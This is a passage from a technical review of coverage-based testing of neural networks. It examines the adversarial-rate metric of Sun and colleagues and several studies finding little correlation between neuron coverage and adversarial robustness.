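A1's sum starts at 0.4. Lowering both inputs by d reduces it by 5d, so d has to be slightly more than 0.08. The solver therefore returns a point just beyond (0.02, −0.08), at an L∞ distance of about 0.08 from the original. The inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1), from the earlier example of sign-sign coverage, cover the same pair but are a distance of 1 apart. With b = 0.1, only the solver's point would be close enough to the original to count as an adversarial example if the labels differed.

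The choice of norm also matters. Linear programming can minimise the L∞ distance, because the condition that no pixel changes by more than d is a set of linear inequalities, but it can't minimise the L₂ distance. For L₀, which counts the changed pixels, Sun and colleagues use a separate optimisation method. In the toy network, the L₀ solution would leave the first input at 0.1 and lower the second to just below −0.4. It changes one input instead of the two changed by the L∞ solution, but its L∞ distance is five times as large.

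Before calling the solver, the method picks the most promising starting point. A neuron whose sum is −1 on some existing test is a better target than one whose sum is −100, once the sums are adjusted for their typical size in each layer. On three MNIST networks, each solver call took Sun and colleagues between 0.49 and 0.94 seconds on a laptop. At those speeds, one call for each of the 22,852 neuron pairs in the network described earlier would take about four and a half hours.

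The paper states that the method is guaranteed to return a pair of inputs if one exists, but this guarantee holds only for one starting input and one fixed activation pattern in the earlier layers. An input with a different pattern in those layers might cover the same neurons, but the solver does not search for such inputs. If the constraints have no solution, the tester learns only that this starting input does not work.

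### Gradient search

Linear programming is too slow for networks with millions of neurons and does not apply to networks with smooth activation functions. For these networks, Sun and colleagues wrote a search that begins with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a well-known attack on neural networks. FGSM calculates whether making each pixel slightly brighter would increase the network's error. It then brightens or darkens every pixel by the same small amount ε, whichever increases the error.

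The search takes an image x and uses FGSM to produce x′. If the two inputs satisfy the coverage condition, it stops. If too many other neurons in the layer have switched, it moves x′ back towards x. Otherwise, the target neurons have not changed enough, so it moves x′ further away. A binary search adjusts the step size, and after a set number of steps the program moves on to the next image. The search can succeed only if a suitable input lies along the path it follows, so a failed search does not show that the pair cannot be covered.

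The two generators differ in how they handle wrong answers. The linear program does not refer to the network's label, and Sun and colleagues stress that they apply the oracle only after generating the tests. Most other coverage tools of the time made finding a wrong answer part of the search. The gradient generator's stopping rule concerns only neurons, but it starts from the output of an attack designed to cause mistakes, so some of its tests may be adversarial before the coverage condition has influenced them.

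### What the adversarial rate measures

The adversarial rate therefore depends on both the network and how it is tested. Changing the coverage criterion alone can change the rate substantially. One MNIST network tested by Sun and colleagues had an adversarial rate of 6.7% under sign-value coverage and 21.1% under value-value coverage, with 100% coverage in both cases.

The distance bound, b, affects the adversarial rate just as directly. Suppose 20 of 100 test pairs end in a change of label, five of them within a distance of 0.05 and the rest between 0.05 and 0.25. For the same network and tests, the adversarial rate is 20% with b = 0.25 and 5% with b = 0.05. Sun and colleagues report how the distances are distributed instead of fixing one bound for all their experiments. Their open-source tool, DeepConcolic, has a default bound of 1/4, according to *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks*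 (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021). On a scale from 0 to 1, this lets every pixel move a quarter of the way from black to white.

The tutorial also shows how much the results depend on the norm and the generator. Its examples include six short runs on one network that sorts small pictures of clothing into ten types. The "feature coverage" criterion in the table summarises each layer by a few combined features, divides each feature's range into intervals and counts the intervals that the tests reach.

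| Criterion | Generator | Norm | Attempts | Final coverage | New tests | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | pixel by pixel | L₀ | 100 | 56.9% | 92 | 4 |
| Neuron coverage | linear programming | L∞ | 10 | 37.8% | 10 | 0 |
| Sign-sign | linear programming | L∞ | 10 | 0.003% | 3 | 0 |
| Sign-sign | gradient search | L∞ | 10 | 1.4% | 7 | 0 |
| Feature coverage | pixel by pixel | L₀ | 10 | 95.6% | 4 | 1 |
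| Feature coverage | linear programming | L∞ | 10 | 86.7% | 5 | 0 |

These runs are demonstrations rather than experiments, since they are short, start from randomly chosen images, and in some cases cover different layers. Still, a reader who treated the adversarial rate as a property of the network would have to choose among 0%, 4% and 25%.

M also depends on the method used to generate tests. The gradient search reached a much higher sign-sign coverage than linear programming partly because Berthier and colleagues relaxed the criterion for it, allowing up to a tenth of the neurons in the first layer of a pair to change sign together. In lecture slides on the work of Sun and colleagues, Huang reports that DeepConcolic reached 89.6% neuron coverage on the CIFAR-10 image dataset with the L∞ norm and 99.7% with L₀. A low M can therefore result from the generator's difficulty in finding tests,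 so it is weak evidence about the network.

### Why 84% and 10% cannot be compared

In the 2019 paper, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 had the highest adversarial rate. Using the gradient search, Sun and colleagues reached more than 90% sign-sign coverage, and on average 84.36% of the generated tests were adversarial, so by their rule the network is clearly not robust.

They also tested VGG16, a much larger network trained on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs. Testing every neuron pair was infeasible, so they sampled 2,000 pairs of features. The first feature in each pair was an arbitrary set of neurons from one layer. When that set was limited to 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% of the layer, the adversarial rates were 10.5%, 13.6% and 14.6%, respectively.

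The two experiments differ too much for their figures to be used to conclude that VGG16 is up to eight times as robust as the CIFAR-10 network. The networks classified different images with different sets of labels, and the tests switched different kinds of features and used different distance bounds. The VGG16 rates also come from a sample of pairs and have no accompanying coverage figure, so the rule about high M and low AE does not apply.

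The three VGG16 rates can't be compared with one another as measures of robustness either, because they come from the same network with the same weights. Enlarging the features changed the size of the perturbations but not the network's robustness. Sun and colleagues found that smaller features led to adversarial examples closer to the original images, so some of the rise from 10.5% to 14.6% may reflect test inputs that were further from the originals.

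This is more obvious in another VGG16 suite, built by searching for inputs that pushed neurons beyond the highest values reached in training. Of its tests, 22.7% were adversarial, with an average L∞ distance of 3.49 (standard deviation 3.88), far larger than in the sign-sign suites. On the scale of the MNIST experiments, where pixels run from 0 to 1, no valid image could change by that much. The higher rate came with much larger changes to the images, so it is not evidence of a weaker network.

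The rate may also depend heavily on a few images. In the published outline of the gradient search, the program goes through the dataset from the beginning for every neuron pair and stops at the first image that works. If the actual program did the same, a few images near the start could have supplied a large share of the test pairs. One image close to a boundary between labels might then account for hundreds of adversarial examples.

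### The distance curve

The adversarial rate does not distinguish barely visible changes from crude ones, so Sun and colleagues add a graph. The horizontal axis shows the L∞ distance from the original input, and the vertical axis shows the percentage of the adversarial examples found that lie within that distance. If a network's curve reaches 80% at a distance of 0.05, four fifths of the adversarial examples found for it involve changes of 0.05 or less.

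They write that a more robust network's curve will show most adversarial examples at a small distance. This contradicts the usual definition of local robustness, which Huang's slides on the work of Sun and colleagues also use, under the name "maximum safe radius". By that definition, a network is fragile at every input that has an adversarial example a small distance away.

The 2019 paper justifies its interpretation by saying that "more effort needs to be made to fool such a DNN". If effort means the size of the change, this supports the opposite conclusion, because small changes are enough to fool this network. Effort could also mean the work of searching for an adversarial example, on the idea that subtle ones are harder to find, but the curve doesn't show how many attempts the search needed. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3 can also change it by only 0.02, so the attack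 never becomes harder because closer adversarial examples exist.

The most likely explanation is a mistake in revision. In the preprint, *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun and colleagues interpret the same graph the opposite way. There, a more robust network has a lower curve near zero because its adversarial examples are further from the originals, and the remark about effort follows from that interpretation. The term "quality" may have caused the confusion. Both versions call an adversarial example better when it is closer to the original, which is a sensible way to rate a test generator, but closer examples indicate a less robust network.

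Even the preprint's reading of the curve can mislead, because the curve always rises to 100%, however few adversarial examples there were. Suppose we test two networks on 1,000 pairs each. The first has two adversarial examples, both at a distance of 0.01. The second has 500, spread evenly between 0 and 0.3. At 0.01 the first curve is already at 100% and the second is at about 3%, so by the preprint's rule the second network looks more robust. But the second network has about 17 adversarial examples within that distance and hundreds more beyond it, while the first has only two in total.

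Multiplying the curve by the adversarial rate solves this problem, because it gives the share of all test pairs that are adversarial within a given distance. At a distance of 0.01, this share is 0.2% for the first network and 1.7% for the second. If the first network had 500 adversarial examples at 0.01 instead of two, its original curve would look the same, but its share would be 50%. The share still depends on the generator, the criterion and the starting images.

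### Full coverage and no adversarial examples

The hardest case for the rule is a fragile network that gets a perfect score. Berthier and colleagues found a mild example in a network that recognises six activities, such as walking and lying down, from 561 measurements based on a phone's motion sensors. A single random input gave 99.4% neuron coverage, and three generated tests, none of them adversarial, raised it to 100%. The network therefore had the best possible result, with M at 100% and AE at 0%. But the tutorial also shows a larger set of generated inputs, and the same network classified 1,714 of them correctly and 54 incorrectly.

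A defender of the method could reasonably reply that neuron coverage is the weakest of the criteria, and that the figure here was partly an accident of the software. The tool read the neurons' values after ReLU had set all the negative ones to zero, so it counted every neuron in those layers as active. Berthier and colleagues themselves conclude that coverage based only on activation patterns is unsuitable for this network. Three tests would also be too few to give a reliable adversarial rate.

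A stronger criterion does not remove the difficulty, though. Consider a network with one input x, one neuron A in its first hidden layer and one neuron B in its second:

A = x − 0.51

B = a − 0.01, where a is the output of A after ReLU

The score for the label "no" is always 0.03, and the score for "yes" is the output of B after ReLU. Suppose a person would answer "no" for every x from 0.4 to 0.6, and the tester starts from x = 0.50 with b = 0.1.

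At 0.50 both neurons are off and the network correctly answers "no". The nearest input that switches both on is 0.52, and linear programming would find it. This covers the only neuron pair, so sign-sign coverage and neuron coverage are both 100%. The answer at 0.52 is still "no", so the adversarial rate is 0%. Yet for every x above 0.55 the score for "yes" is more than 0.03 and the network gives the wrong answer. A quarter of the inputs within b of the starting point are adversarial, so ten inputs drawn at random from that range would include at least one adversarial input with a probability of about 94%.

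The generator searches for the nearest input that changes the neurons' states, while robustness depends on the nearest input that changes the label. The closer the generator keeps x′ to x, the less of the permitted range it explores, and once the pair is covered, the criterion doesn't require any further search. FGSM would fail here too, since both neurons are off at 0.50 and small changes in x don't affect the scores. A low adversarial rate from the gradient search can therefore be the result of a zero gradient.

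Real networks have many more neurons, and therefore more tests, so some tests may fall in regions that this example misses. But the tests can still stay very close to the original images. In the tutorial's sign-sign run with gradient search, the reported distances were about 0.008, while the permitted distance was 0.25. All seven tests passed, but this is very little evidence of how the network behaves at distances of 0.1 or 0.2.

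To help with this, DeepConcolic can require each new input to differ from the original by a minimum amount, chosen at random up to about 0.1 by default. In the one-input example, this random minimum would produce an adversarial example about half the time. A fixed minimum of 0.06 would produce one every time, raising the adversarial rate from 0% to 100% without changing the network or its coverage.

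*Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (2020), which used DeepConcolic, claims only that such testing increases confidence. How much confidence a passed test deserves depends on how far the test input was from the original and how thoroughly the generator searched for an input that would change the label, but M and AE measure neither.

Guo and colleagues make a broader criticism of concolic testing, which is that neuron activations give only a shallow representation of how a network behaves. One criterion in the concolic paper avoids this by measuring the steepness of the network's output directly. Sun and colleagues divide the input space into small regions and choose a constant c. A region X is covered if the tests include two inputs in it, x and x′, for which

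‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ − c‖x − x′‖ > 0

where f is the network's output. Such a pair proves that the output changes faster than c allows, so c is not a valid Lipschitz constant there. High coverage is then a bad sign for the network, the reverse of its role in the rule about M and AE.

In the one-input example, the correct label leads by 0.03 at x = 0.50. A Lipschitz constant of 0.3 for that lead would guarantee the correct answer within a distance of 0.1. The inputs 0.52 and 0.60 refute that constant, because the lead shrinks by 0.08 over a distance of 0.08, a rate of 1. The tester would learn that the guarantee fails, which sign-sign coverage did not reveal. If the search finds no such pair, however, the region stays uncovered, either because the output never changes that fast or because the search missed the place where it does.

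## Whether a network's coverage tracks its robustness

Coverage depends on the test suite as well as the network, whereas robustness is a property of the network alone. To compare coverage with robustness across many networks, a researcher must first choose which tests to run on each network, and both of the obvious choices cause problems.

Equally robust networks can have very different coverage on the same tests simply because their structures differ. In the toy network from earlier, two tests activated five of the six neurons, for a neuron coverage of 83%. Adding six neurons with outgoing weights of zero doesn't change how the network labels any input, so it stays exactly as robust. But neuron coverage on the same two tests drops to 5/12, or 42%, if the new neurons' biases keep them off, and rises to 11/12, or 92%, if the biases keep them on.

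The alternative is to generate a new suite for each network, but a generator that aims for coverage keeps adding tests until coverage is high, whatever the network. Sekhon's three LeNet networks reached an average of 98.5%. When every network's coverage is close to 100%, coverage can't be used to rank them.

Both difficulties concern what could happen. Nobody deliberately adds useless neurons to a network, so coverage might still rise and fall with robustness among networks that people actually train, but only experiments can show whether it does.

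### A hundred networks on fixed test sets

Dong, Liu and colleagues described their study, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (preprint 2019, published March 2020), as the largest on the question to date. They trained 14 network designs from four families (LeNet, VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet) on MNIST and 11 of them on CIFAR-10, where LeNet wasn't feasible, giving 25 seed networks.

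Dong and colleagues then attacked each seed network with three methods: FGSM, the quick gradient method described earlier; JSMA, which changes the few pixels with the most influence on the answer; and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for small changes that cause a confident mistake. For each attack, they added the successful adversarial examples to the original training data and retrained the network. This produced three retrained networks per seed, or 75 in all, for a total of 100 networks including the seeds.

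Dong and colleagues kept the test suite fixed, running every network on the standard test set for its data. They measured coverage under eight criteria: neuron coverage, five criteria from DeepGauge and the two versions of surprise adequacy. They measured robustness using CLEVER scores under three norms and an upper bound on the network's global Lipschitz constant. A robust network should have a high CLEVER score and a low Lipschitz constant.

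To compare the two sets of figures they used Kendall's rank correlation, τ. Take every possible pair of networks and ask whether the one with higher coverage also has the higher CLEVER score. Then, leaving ties aside,

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / (all pairs)

A τ of 1 means that coverage and CLEVER rank the networks identically, −1 means that the rankings are opposite, and 0 means that they agree on as many pairs of networks as they disagree on. Dong and colleagues call a correlation low if its absolute value is below 0.4.

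Neuron coverage correlated negatively with the CLEVER scores, with Kendall's τ between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage was the more robust one in only about 35% of pairs. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant on either dataset. On MNIST, none of the other seven criteria correlated significantly with any robustness measure. On CIFAR-10, multisection coverage, top-k coverage and one version of surprise adequacy correlated negatively with CLEVER. The only positive link was a weak one between strong activation coverage and CLEVER on CIFAR-10.

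That positive result is weak evidence. Eight criteria, four robustness measures and two datasets give 64 correlations. If coverage and robustness were unrelated, about three of these would still look significant by chance at the usual 5% significance level.

Differences between the families could have produced the negative results, so they do not mean that coverage makes networks fragile. For example, three networks from one family might have coverage of 90%, 91% and 92% and CLEVER scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, while three from another family have coverage of 60%, 61% and 62% and scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Within each family, higher coverage always goes with higher robustness. But across all six networks, the one with higher coverage has the higher score in only six of the 15 pairs, so τ is −0.2, well inside the range that Dong and colleagues found for neuron coverage. They report that correlations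 varied between families, and that GoogLeNet networks often behaved in the opposite way to the others, especially in comparisons between properties of the attacks and gains in robustness.

The Lipschitz measure has a similar weakness. For simple networks, Dong and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the constants for each layer. If every layer has a constant of 2, a five-layer network gets 32 and a 20-layer network gets more than a million. Across designs as different as LeNet-1 and ResNet-101, the result may depend more on depth than on how easily small changes fool the network. The CLEVER results are therefore the more informative part of the study.

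### Whether raising coverage raised robustness

The retrained networks allow a second comparison, closer to what a developer would do. Testers find adversarial examples that increase the test set's coverage, and the developer retrains the network on them. If coverage is a good guide, retraining on the examples that add the most coverage should improve robustness the most.

Dong and colleagues found no such relationship for any criterion. The only significant result was a negative correlation between the change in top-k coverage and the change in CLEVER on CIFAR-10. The direction of this result is uncertain because their definition, as worded, subtracts the new coverage from the old. Under that definition, a negative correlation would mean that larger gains in coverage went with larger gains in robustness.

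They offer two explanations and ask readers to treat both with caution. One is that the criteria are too weak to distinguish robust networks from fragile ones, since a handful of inputs can achieve high coverage. They cite Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), who argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that adversarial examples lie throughout the space that the criteria divide up. If so, covering more of that space doesn't separate its safe parts from its dangerous ones.

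The other explanation is that neural networks are hard to repair selectively. A programmer can correct a faulty line and leave the rest of the program alone, but retraining adjusts weights throughout the network by a partly random process and may produce a quite different network. Training on a test that exposes a real weakness therefore may not make the network more robust.

### How far the hundred networks can be trusted

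MNIST and CIFAR-10 each contain small images with ten possible labels, and a network's behaviour on them may not carry over to images from a car's camera. The CLEVER scores are also rough for the largest networks. A single score for GoogLeNet-22 took 12 hours on a graphics processor, so for the GoogLeNet family Dong and colleagues used only 50 images and took fewer samples around each.

Noisy scores can hide a real correlation, but the same analysis that found none for coverage could detect a moderate one elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, gains in CLEVER correlated moderately with two measures of how well a retrained network preserved the original's performance.

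A more serious problem is that the networks are not independent. The 56 MNIST networks are 14 designs in four versions each, and the 44 CIFAR-10 networks are 11 designs in four versions each. If only the designs counted as separate observations, τ would have to reach about 0.4 on MNIST and nearly 0.5 on CIFAR-10 to be significant. None of the neuron coverage results comes close to these thresholds. The study is good evidence against a strong positive relationship between neuron coverage and robustness, but it can't rule out a weak one and doesn't establish a negative one.

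### Following one design as coverage grows

Comparing versions of a single network design removes the differences between families. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) did this in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, using eight networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They generated a large pool of adversarial examples, picked the 250 that increased coverage most and added them to the training data. They repeated this ten times and trained a new version of the network on each of the 11 training sets. They measured coverage on the training data, while Dong and colleagues measured it on a separate test set.

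Coverage grew with each step, but none of the 11 robustness measures that Yan and colleagues tracked improved steadily. These measures included the share of attacks that succeeded and the size of the changes those attacks needed. Yan and colleagues also calculated Kendall correlations between coverage and these measures over all the networks and datasets. The correlations ranged from −0.4 to 0.4. For the share of successful attacks, the most direct of the measures, they stayed between −0.2 and 0.2 under every coverage criterion.

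Coverage varied little in this experiment, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Neuron coverage with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3 was already 100% on the original data, and coverage under some other criteria started above 98%. The 2,500 added images are only about 4% of the MNIST training set, so chance variation between training runs may account for much of the change in robustness.

In a further experiment, which gave clearer results, Yan and colleagues retrained networks on examples from coverage-guided tools, which blur, rotate or otherwise transform images. They trained other copies against projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack that repeats the FGSM step many times while staying within a fixed distance of the original image. On SVHN, coverage-guided retraining raised accuracy on coverage-guided examples by 5 to 7 percentage points, but accuracy under PGD remained between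 0% and 1.1%. Training against PGD raised accuracy under PGD to between 45% and 51%, but lowered accuracy on coverage-guided examples by about 5 points.

A network can become more robust to one kind of change and remain vulnerable to another. A coverage figure doesn't indicate which kind of robustness, if any, has improved.

### Training a network to have high coverage

Correlations can't show whether coverage causes robustness. Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, tested this more directly in a preprint dated 5 July 2023, by training networks to have high coverage. Ordinary criteria count events, so they don't change smoothly with the weights and a training algorithm can't easily maximise them. Piat and colleagues therefore defined a smooth version. For each neuron, they estimate how its values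 are distributed over a fixed range and measure how far this distribution is from an even spread. Coverage is highest when the neuron uses its whole range equally. Training then minimises

(error on the training data) − ν × (coverage)

where ν sets the importance of coverage. Their published results use ν = 100.

They compared ten ways of training under nine conditions, on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and FMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Four of the ten show the main pattern. The figures give accuracy under a PGD attack:

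| Training | SVHN | FMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24% | 7% | 13% |
| Ordinary, plus coverage | 47% | 18% | 28% |
| Against PGD | 88% | 91% | 71% |
| Against PGD with a coverage term | 65% | 54% | 34% |

Piat and colleagues conclude that coverage is not clearly correlated with robustness, and that neuron coverage is not a relevant metric for measuring or improving robustness. In the top half of the table, however, adding coverage to ordinary training roughly doubled accuracy under PGD on all three datasets and hardly changed clean accuracy. They attribute the gain to regularisation, the general benefit of discouraging a network from fitting its training data too closely.

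The benefit was uneven, though. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, coverage training raised accuracy from 27% to 35% on SVHN and made no difference on the other two datasets. When the attack combined Carlini-Wagner with a search for higher coverage, the coverage-trained networks were much less accurate than the ordinary ones, at 46% against 71% on SVHN and 24% against 57% on CIFAR-10. These results, from the paper's own tables, contradict its statement that coverage training improved on ordinary training by every measure of robustness.

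In the bottom half of the table, the coverage term also changes the attack that the network trains against. The attack has to raise coverage as well as cause mistakes, so it produces weaker adversarial examples and the network learns less from them. This is a reason not to mix the two aims during training, but it is little evidence of whether networks with high coverage tend to be robust. The paper doesn't report a correlation coefficient or the coverage that each trained network reached, which a reader would need to calculate one.

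### Transformers

All these experiments used image classifiers of modest size. Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of words or parts of words and have far more neurons. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) applied seven coverage criteria to transformers released between 2018 and 2023. They believe their study is the first to examine traditional neuron coverage criteria on such models. They compared test suites rather than the robustness of different networks, so they did not repeat Dong and colleagues' study for language models.

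Their figures do show that the problem with fixed suites is at least as bad for transformers. They ran suites of 5,000 correctly classified texts through each model. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.5, averaged over the classification tasks, was 60% for LLaMA-2, 97% for T5 and 99.9% for BERT. The models differ in size, structure and training, and these percentages don't show which is hardest to fool.

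Ren and colleagues also ran a control in which they added two kinds of altered text to the original suite: adversarial texts, whose small changes flipped the model's answer, and noisy texts, whose similar changes left the answer the same. Both kinds raised coverage for most criteria. In LLaMA-style models, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 percentage points with the adversarial texts and 21.6 with the noisy ones. Excluding two variants of one criterion that behaved erratically, the two increases differed by about 0.3 points on average.

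This suggests why coverage does not track robustness. A small change to a text raises coverage by almost the same amount whether the model keeps its answer, as a robust model would, or changes it. In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues still list the connection between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge.

### Coverage together with the adversarial rate

A defender of the 2019 proposal could reply that these studies test a claim Sun and colleagues did not make. Sun and colleagues interpret coverage, M, only together with the adversarial rate, AE, whereas Dong and colleagues test the simpler assumption that a network with higher coverage is more likely to be robust. Dong and colleagues also leave out the MC/DC-style criteria, which they say don't apply to ResNet and GoogLeNet. Yan and colleagues and Piat and colleagues leave out those criteria too, so none of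 these results concerns sign-sign coverage, which is central to the proposal.

The reply is fair, but it greatly limits what M can be used for. If M doesn't track robustness, then all the information about robustness in the pair comes from AE, and M is useful only for showing that the tests were not too easy. For M to show that, a fragile network should fail many of the tests that raise its coverage.

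One attack in the study by Piat and colleagues comes close to testing this. It alters test images, within a fixed limit, to raise coverage as much as possible, not to cause mistakes. On networks with ordinary training, accuracy fell from 95% to 92% on SVHN, from 93% to 91% on FMNIST and from 82% to 81% on CIFAR-10. PGD reduced accuracy on the same networks to 24%, 7% and 13%. A tester who relied on the coverage attack would have recorded an adversarial rate of roughly 1% to 3% and, by the rule, might have called all three networks robust.

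This is a reason for caution, but it does not disprove that coverage tracks robustness. Piat and colleagues used their own smooth measure of coverage and did not report how much the attack raised it. The generators of Sun and colleagues target individual pairs of neurons. The one that starts from FGSM should find more mistakes, but these may be due to the FGSM attack rather than the coverage condition.

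A fair test of the pairing would compare many networks of one design, given different amounts of adversarial training so that their robustness differs. Researchers would run the same generator on each network, with the same criterion, starting images and distance limit, and check whether AE ranks the networks in the same order as CLEVER or, for small networks, a verified safe distance. They would also need a control in which the altered images lie equally far from the originals but are generated without regard to coverage. If the control ranked the networks just as well, coverage would add nothing. None of the studies described here includes this comparison. A high AE can still expose a fragile network, but the pairing, though reasonable in principle, lacks experimental support as a way to quantify robustness through coverage.

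## Whether tests chosen for coverage find more failures

A low adversarial rate is evidence that a network is robust only if the tests that raised coverage would have exposed its weaknesses. Software engineers similarly assume that tests with higher code coverage find more faults in ordinary programs, and that assumption is doubtful too. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2014 study by Inozemtseva and Holmes that found no strong correlation between a test suite's code coverage and its effectiveness.

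Some experiments on neural networks count the failures a test suite finds, while others retrain the network on those failures and measure how much it improves. The results can differ, because a tool might find thousands of failures but retraining on them might improve the network very little. The assumption behind the adversarial rate is about finding failures, so retraining experiments test it only indirectly.

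### Coverage or the adversarial search

Early support for choosing tests by coverage came from experiments where adding adversarial examples to a test set raised coverage. Ma and colleagues saw this under most of their DeepGauge criteria. But these results only show that failures can raise coverage. Harmless inputs can raise it almost as much, as Ren and colleagues found with noisy texts.

In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li and colleagues questioned why coverage-guided tools find failures. The criteria divide the input space finely, and they found adversarial examples throughout it, while natural images were very sparse. They concluded that the tools probably find failures because they search for adversarial examples rather than because they reach high coverage.

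Suppose a criterion divides a network's behaviour into 100 regions, each containing some adversarial images and many that the network handles correctly. One tester runs an attack in each region and finds 100 failures. Another picks a slightly altered image at random from each region and finds none. Both test suites have 100% coverage, so coverage can't explain the difference in failures.

The argument applies directly to the gradient search of Sun and colleagues, which starts from the output of an attack. It applies less to their linear programming generator, which isn't designed to cause mistakes. But if adversarial examples are everywhere, that generator may still find some just by moving away from the original image, whichever neurons it targets.

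Li and colleagues also studied natural mistakes, which are unaltered images that the network misclassifies. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner, 2022) summarises their result that the number of misclassified images in a test set did not correlate with the set's structural coverage. Li and colleagues suggest that the criteria are too coarse for adversarial examples and too fine for natural mistakes. A criterion is too coarse if its regions contain both right and wrong answers, because one correct answer is then little evidence about the rest of its region. It is too fine if most of its regions contain no natural image, because a tester can't fill those regions with realistic tests. Li and colleagues call their exploration preliminary, and it appeared as a short paper, so it is better evidence that the explanation is plausible than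 that it holds for every criterion.

Coverage can also miss natural mistakes, because a network can fail on things it never learned to recognise. High coverage implies that the tests exercised many of the features the network learned in training. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that this may only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases. If a sign-reading network never saw a snow-covered sign in training, it may have no neurons that respond specifically to one. A test suite without snow-covered signs could then reach full coverage, and the coverage report would not show the gap.

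### Pushing neuron coverage up

Harel-Canada and colleagues built a generator that deliberately raises neuron coverage and checked whether the resulting suites were any better. They started with two standard attacks, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, and added a term that rewards evenly spread activity within a layer. For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the generator minimises

α × (attack loss) + (size of the change) + λ × (unevenness of the neurons' outputs)

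The attack loss is low when the network makes a mistake. The weight λ sets how strongly the generator favours even activity, which tends to activate neurons that would otherwise be inactive. Harel-Canada and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 100,000, along with the layers it applied to and the settings of each attack. They produced 2,095 test suites for eight networks: four for MNIST, two for CIFAR-10 and two that steer a car from video frames. Each suite began with 100 images spread evenly over the classes.

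The extra term usually raised coverage. With an activation threshold of 0.2, the suites' neuron coverage was on average 17% higher than that of the original images in relative terms (for example, a rise from 20% to 23.4%). With a threshold of 0.75, average coverage fell for both driving networks.

As λ increased, the attacks succeeded less often:

| λ | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
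| 1 | 53% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 100 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 38% |
| 100,000 | 35% |

This is strong evidence that maximising neuron coverage is a poor way to find adversarial examples. It is weaker evidence about coverage in general, because a larger λ shifts the generator's objective away from causing mistakes. High-coverage test suites built another way might not find fewer failures.

Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore also calculated correlations between coverage and three properties of a good suite. The first was *defect detection*, measured by attack success. For *naturalness* they used two standard scores for computer-generated images. The Inception Score is high when another network recognises each image confidently and the set contains a variety of objects. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the altered images with the originals as a set, and a lower distance means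 more natural images. *Output impartiality* is a measure borrowed from ecology, where it describes how evenly a habitat's animals are divided among species. Here it describes how evenly the network's answers are divided among C labels:

−(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_C log p_C) / log C

where p₁ is the share of answers that give the first label, and so on. The score is 1 if every label is equally common and 0 if the network gives the same answer every time.

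Each property has 64 correlations. Harel-Canada and colleagues counted a correlation as support for coverage only if it was in the right direction and at least 0.7 in size:

| Property | Strong support for coverage | Correlation in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Output impartiality | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The abstract concludes that higher neuron coverage leads to fewer defects detected, less natural inputs and more biased predictions. The body of the paper is more cautiously worded, describing the result as a lack of correlation and explicitly not claiming that neuron coverage is useless.

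Coverage was not consistently correlated with defect detection. For seven of the eight combinations of attack and threshold, the average correlation across networks was close to zero, between −0.08 and 0.10. The exception was the Carlini-Wagner attack with a threshold of 0, where the average was −0.38. Individual networks varied a great deal. For the ten-layer MNIST network under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the correlation was −0.67 with a threshold of 0 and 0.76 with a threshold of 0.2. The test suites were the same, so changing the definition of an active neuron was enough to reverse the conclusion. For ResNet56, a network that classifies CIFAR-10 images, five of the eight correlations were between 0.52 and 0.59. These moderate correlations favour coverage but fall short of the 0.7 requirement.

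The evidence on naturalness is more consistent. The average correlation between coverage and FID was positive for every combination of attack and threshold, ranging from 0.08 to 0.53, so suites with higher coverage tended to contain less natural images. The paper overstates this result when it says that raising coverage "invariably" raises FID, because eight of the 32 individual correlations are negative. The effect can be large. One suite with 29% neuron coverage had an FID of 0.10, while another with 33% had an FID of 2.96.

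Unnatural images matter because a wrong answer on a meaningless image doesn't need fixing. Harel-Canada and colleagues ran a similar analysis on test suites from DeepXplore and DeepTest, two existing coverage-guided tools. They found that many of the driving scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering angles as the expected answers, even though no driver could tell from a white image which way to steer. Counting wrong answers on these images as failures would overstate both the tool's success and the network's weakness.

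The claim about biased predictions has the least support. The average correlations between coverage and impartiality are all slightly positive, from 0.01 to 0.35, so on average the answers were more evenly spread in suites with higher coverage. But a high impartiality score may only mean that the attacks didn't work. Each suite begins with balanced classes, so the answers stay balanced if the network answers correctly at first and every attack fails.

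The claim rests mainly on a separate MNIST experiment. Some digits activate more neurons than others, and images of 8 activate the most on average. A generator can therefore raise coverage by making other digits look more like an 8 to the network. Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them until neuron coverage was about 40% higher. The network then labelled 45% of the altered images as 8.

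This convincingly shows how the bias can arise, although only for one network and one dataset. The paper's impartiality score of 0.26 for this suite can't be right. If 45% of the answers were 8 and the rest were all one other digit, the score would be 0.30, and spreading the rest over more digits would raise it.

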